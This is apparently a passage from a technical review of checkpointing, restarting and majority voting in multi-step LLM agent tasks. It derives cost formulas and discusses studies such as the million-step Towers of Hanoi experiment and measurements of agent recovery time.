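On the ten tasks that the agent solved, a checkpoint saved 49 seconds on average, but almost all of the benefit came from the first one. One checkpoint saved 100 seconds compared with none (95% interval 72 to 131). A second checkpoint, one step later, added a net 1 second, with an interval from 9.5 seconds longer to 8.4 seconds shorter. These figures include the time to save a checkpoint, which averaged 4.4 seconds. Restoring one took 9.7 seconds on average.

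The second checkpoint took 4.4 seconds to make and protected 42 seconds of work, so it should have saved about 37 seconds if a resumed agent simply repeated its lost work. The recovery times may explain why it did not. The table's middle column gives the total time the remaining steps took in the original runs.

| Recovery began from | Work left in the original runs (seconds) | Measured recovery time (seconds) |
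|---|---|---|
| The start | 233 | 227 |
| After step 1 | 61 | 109 |
| After step 2 | 15 | 103 |
| After step 3 | 5 | 96 |

The rows cover somewhat different tasks, so small differences between them mean little. But an agent with only a few seconds of work left still needed more than a minute and a half. It probably spent much of that time rereading the code and checking what was already there. This would count as recovery time in the checkpoint formulas, and it is far longer than the 9.7 seconds needed to restore the files. Recovery this slow makes closely spaced checkpoints less useful.

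The tasks were short, with three or four steps, and the first step took 74% of the working time. The study is therefore weak evidence about where to put checkpoints in a task with many slow steps. Akewar and Ranjan make the same point and suggest longer software builds as a better test.

### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave every step to a fresh agent. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

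Each agent received the rules, a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the new position. Several agents answered independently, and the system accepted an answer once it had k more votes than any other. The system discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more often wrong.

Meyerson and colleagues also derived the cost of giving each agent more than one step. Let s be the number of steps in the task, m the number given to one agent, p the chance that a step is correct, and c the cost of a step. An agent gets all m steps right with probability p^m. To simplify the vote, they assume a single rival answer, which appears with probability (1 − p)p^(m−1). The chance that an answer is one of the two is the sum,

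p^m + (1 − p)p^(m−1) = p^(m−1),

so the system needs 1/p^(m−1) answers on average for each useful vote, and each answer costs cm.

A useful vote favours the correct answer with probability p and the rival with probability 1 − p. The correct answer's lead therefore grows by 2p − 1 per vote on average, and reaches k after about k/(2p − 1) votes. Multiplying by the s/m subtasks gives

expected cost ≈ c·s·k / ((2p − 1)·p^(m−1)).

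The rival wins a subtask with probability about ((1 − p)/p)^k. k has to grow with the logarithm of s to keep the whole task free of errors, so with one step per agent, the cost is proportional to s·ln s.

The formula closely resembles the one for checkpoints with late detection. If a perfect test runs every m steps and a failed segment starts again, the expected cost is c·s/p^m. Writing p as e^(−β) gives c·s·e^(βm), which grows exponentially with the segment length m and linearly with the total length s. Voting replaces the perfect test and multiplies the cost by about k. If one agent has to do the whole task, m equals s and the cost grows exponentially with task length, as it does when a failed task restarts from scratch.

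The next table applies both formulas to a million steps with a 1% error rate per step and a 95% chance of an error-free result under voting. Costs are multiples of the cost of doing each step once.

| Steps per subtask | Lead needed (votes) | Cost with voting | Cost with a free, perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.1 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 4 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 70,000 | 23,000 |

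The experiment used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, and accepted a move once it led by three votes. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The model's error rate was roughly one in a thousand for answers of normal length. At that rate, a run without voting would have had about a one in 10⁴⁵⁶ chance of finishing without an error. The number of undecided moves fell exponentially after the first three rounds of voting, as the theory predicts, although one move took 18 rounds.

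The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The position of the disks is a complete checkpoint that fits in a few lines, so an agent needs no other history. Each step has one correct move under the given strategy, which makes votes easy to compare. The moves are also about equally hard, and error rates did not rise noticeably with the number of disks. In a trial on 10,000 moves, two independent runs never erred on the same move.

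Few real projects have these properties. An agent repairing software usually has to find the steps as it goes, and two correct repairs may look quite different. Voting also fails if most agents make the same mistake. Meyerson and colleagues gave the agents the strategy so that they could test carrying out a plan separately from making one, and they leave open which tasks can be split this way. They also ran the full puzzle only with one step per agent, so they derived the exponential rise in cost with m but did not measure it.

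### How far the experiments test the theory

None of the four studies measured how total time grows with task length under natural, repeated failures.

| Study | Task lengths | What it measured | Source of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and colleagues | 82 tasks, grouped by how long the continuing agent ran | Success | The agents' own errors |
| Zhang and Liu | 2, 4 and 8 steps | Actions taken | One scripted failure |
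| Akewar and Ranjan | 3 or 4 steps | Time to recover | One injected crash |
| Meyerson and colleagues | 1,048,575 steps | Errors and rounds of voting | The model's own errors |

Zhuang and colleagues found that going back helped more on tasks where the continuing agent ran for longer. But an agent that gets stuck also runs for longer, because it has to fail five times in a row before it stops. The group of longer runs therefore includes tasks on which continuing went badly, and those tasks may not have a long ideal time.

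The arithmetic experiment by Zhao and colleagues comes closer to a quantitative test. Besides forecasting the cost of restarting a chain, they forecast how often to check and save. Suppose each step is correct with probability q, a check costs as much as v steps, and an error sends the agent back to the last check. With a check every k steps, the late-detection formula gives a cost per useful step of

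(k + v)/(k·q^k).

With β = −ln q, this is lowest at

k = [√(v² + 4v/β) − v]/2.

Zhao and colleagues derived a rule for choosing the interval between checks from the error rate and the work each check takes. At the 4.9% error rate in their calibration runs, the best interval is four steps if a check takes as much work as one step, and seven if it takes as much as four. Their forecasts for GPT-6 Astra were right about the best interval for every amount of work per check they tested. A program did the checking, so the result does not cover checks by another language model.

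A small experiment with the same chain could test whether completion time grows exponentially or linearly with the number of operations. At a 4.9% error rate, chains of 16, 32 and 64 operations should take about 36, 160 and 1,600 steps if each is checked only at the end and restarted after an error. If progress is checked and saved every four operations, and this adds no steps, they should take about 20, 39 and 78. A rough measurement would be enough to show the difference at 64 operations.

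In Huang's 2026 measurements of one coding agent, the first attempt cost $0.70 for each task completed. Each additional task completed cost about $3 on the second attempt, $7 on the third and $10 on the fourth. The cost rose because the tasks differed in difficulty, and the rise isn't evidence about the effect of task length.

Failed attempts can also last longer than successful ones, which the basic model does not allow. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), failed runs took 4.07 times as long as successful ones and cost 1.27 times as much. If failed attempts at a task last a times as long as a successful one, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, restarting takes

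E[X] = t(1 + a(1/p − 1)).

With p = 0.5 and a = 4.07, the average completion time is 5.1 times the ideal, compared with twice the ideal if all attempts last equally long. The first figure probably overstates the effect, since harder tasks fail more often and take longer.

Cost can also grow faster than task length when nothing fails. Zhao and colleagues show that if an agent rereads its whole history before every step, the total text it reads grows with the square of the number of steps, but the total grows only linearly if the agent reads just what the next step needs. Cost growing faster than task length is therefore not enough to show that failures destroy work. Showing that would also require the cost of successful attempts at each length.

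The crashes injected in these studies are more like power cuts, which fit the basic model, than like an agent's own mistakes. Such crashes matter in practice. Yang cites a 2026 survey by the monitoring company Datadog in which 5% of calls to language models returned errors. But an agent that misunderstands a requirement may keep working and save the misunderstanding with the rest of its work.

*SecondChance* (2026) tests how well agents recover from mistakes of this kind. Each checkpoint holds the state just after an error in a recorded run, together with the history the agent had seen. Restoring the checkpoint also restores the error, so the agent has to recognise the mistake and correct its effects.
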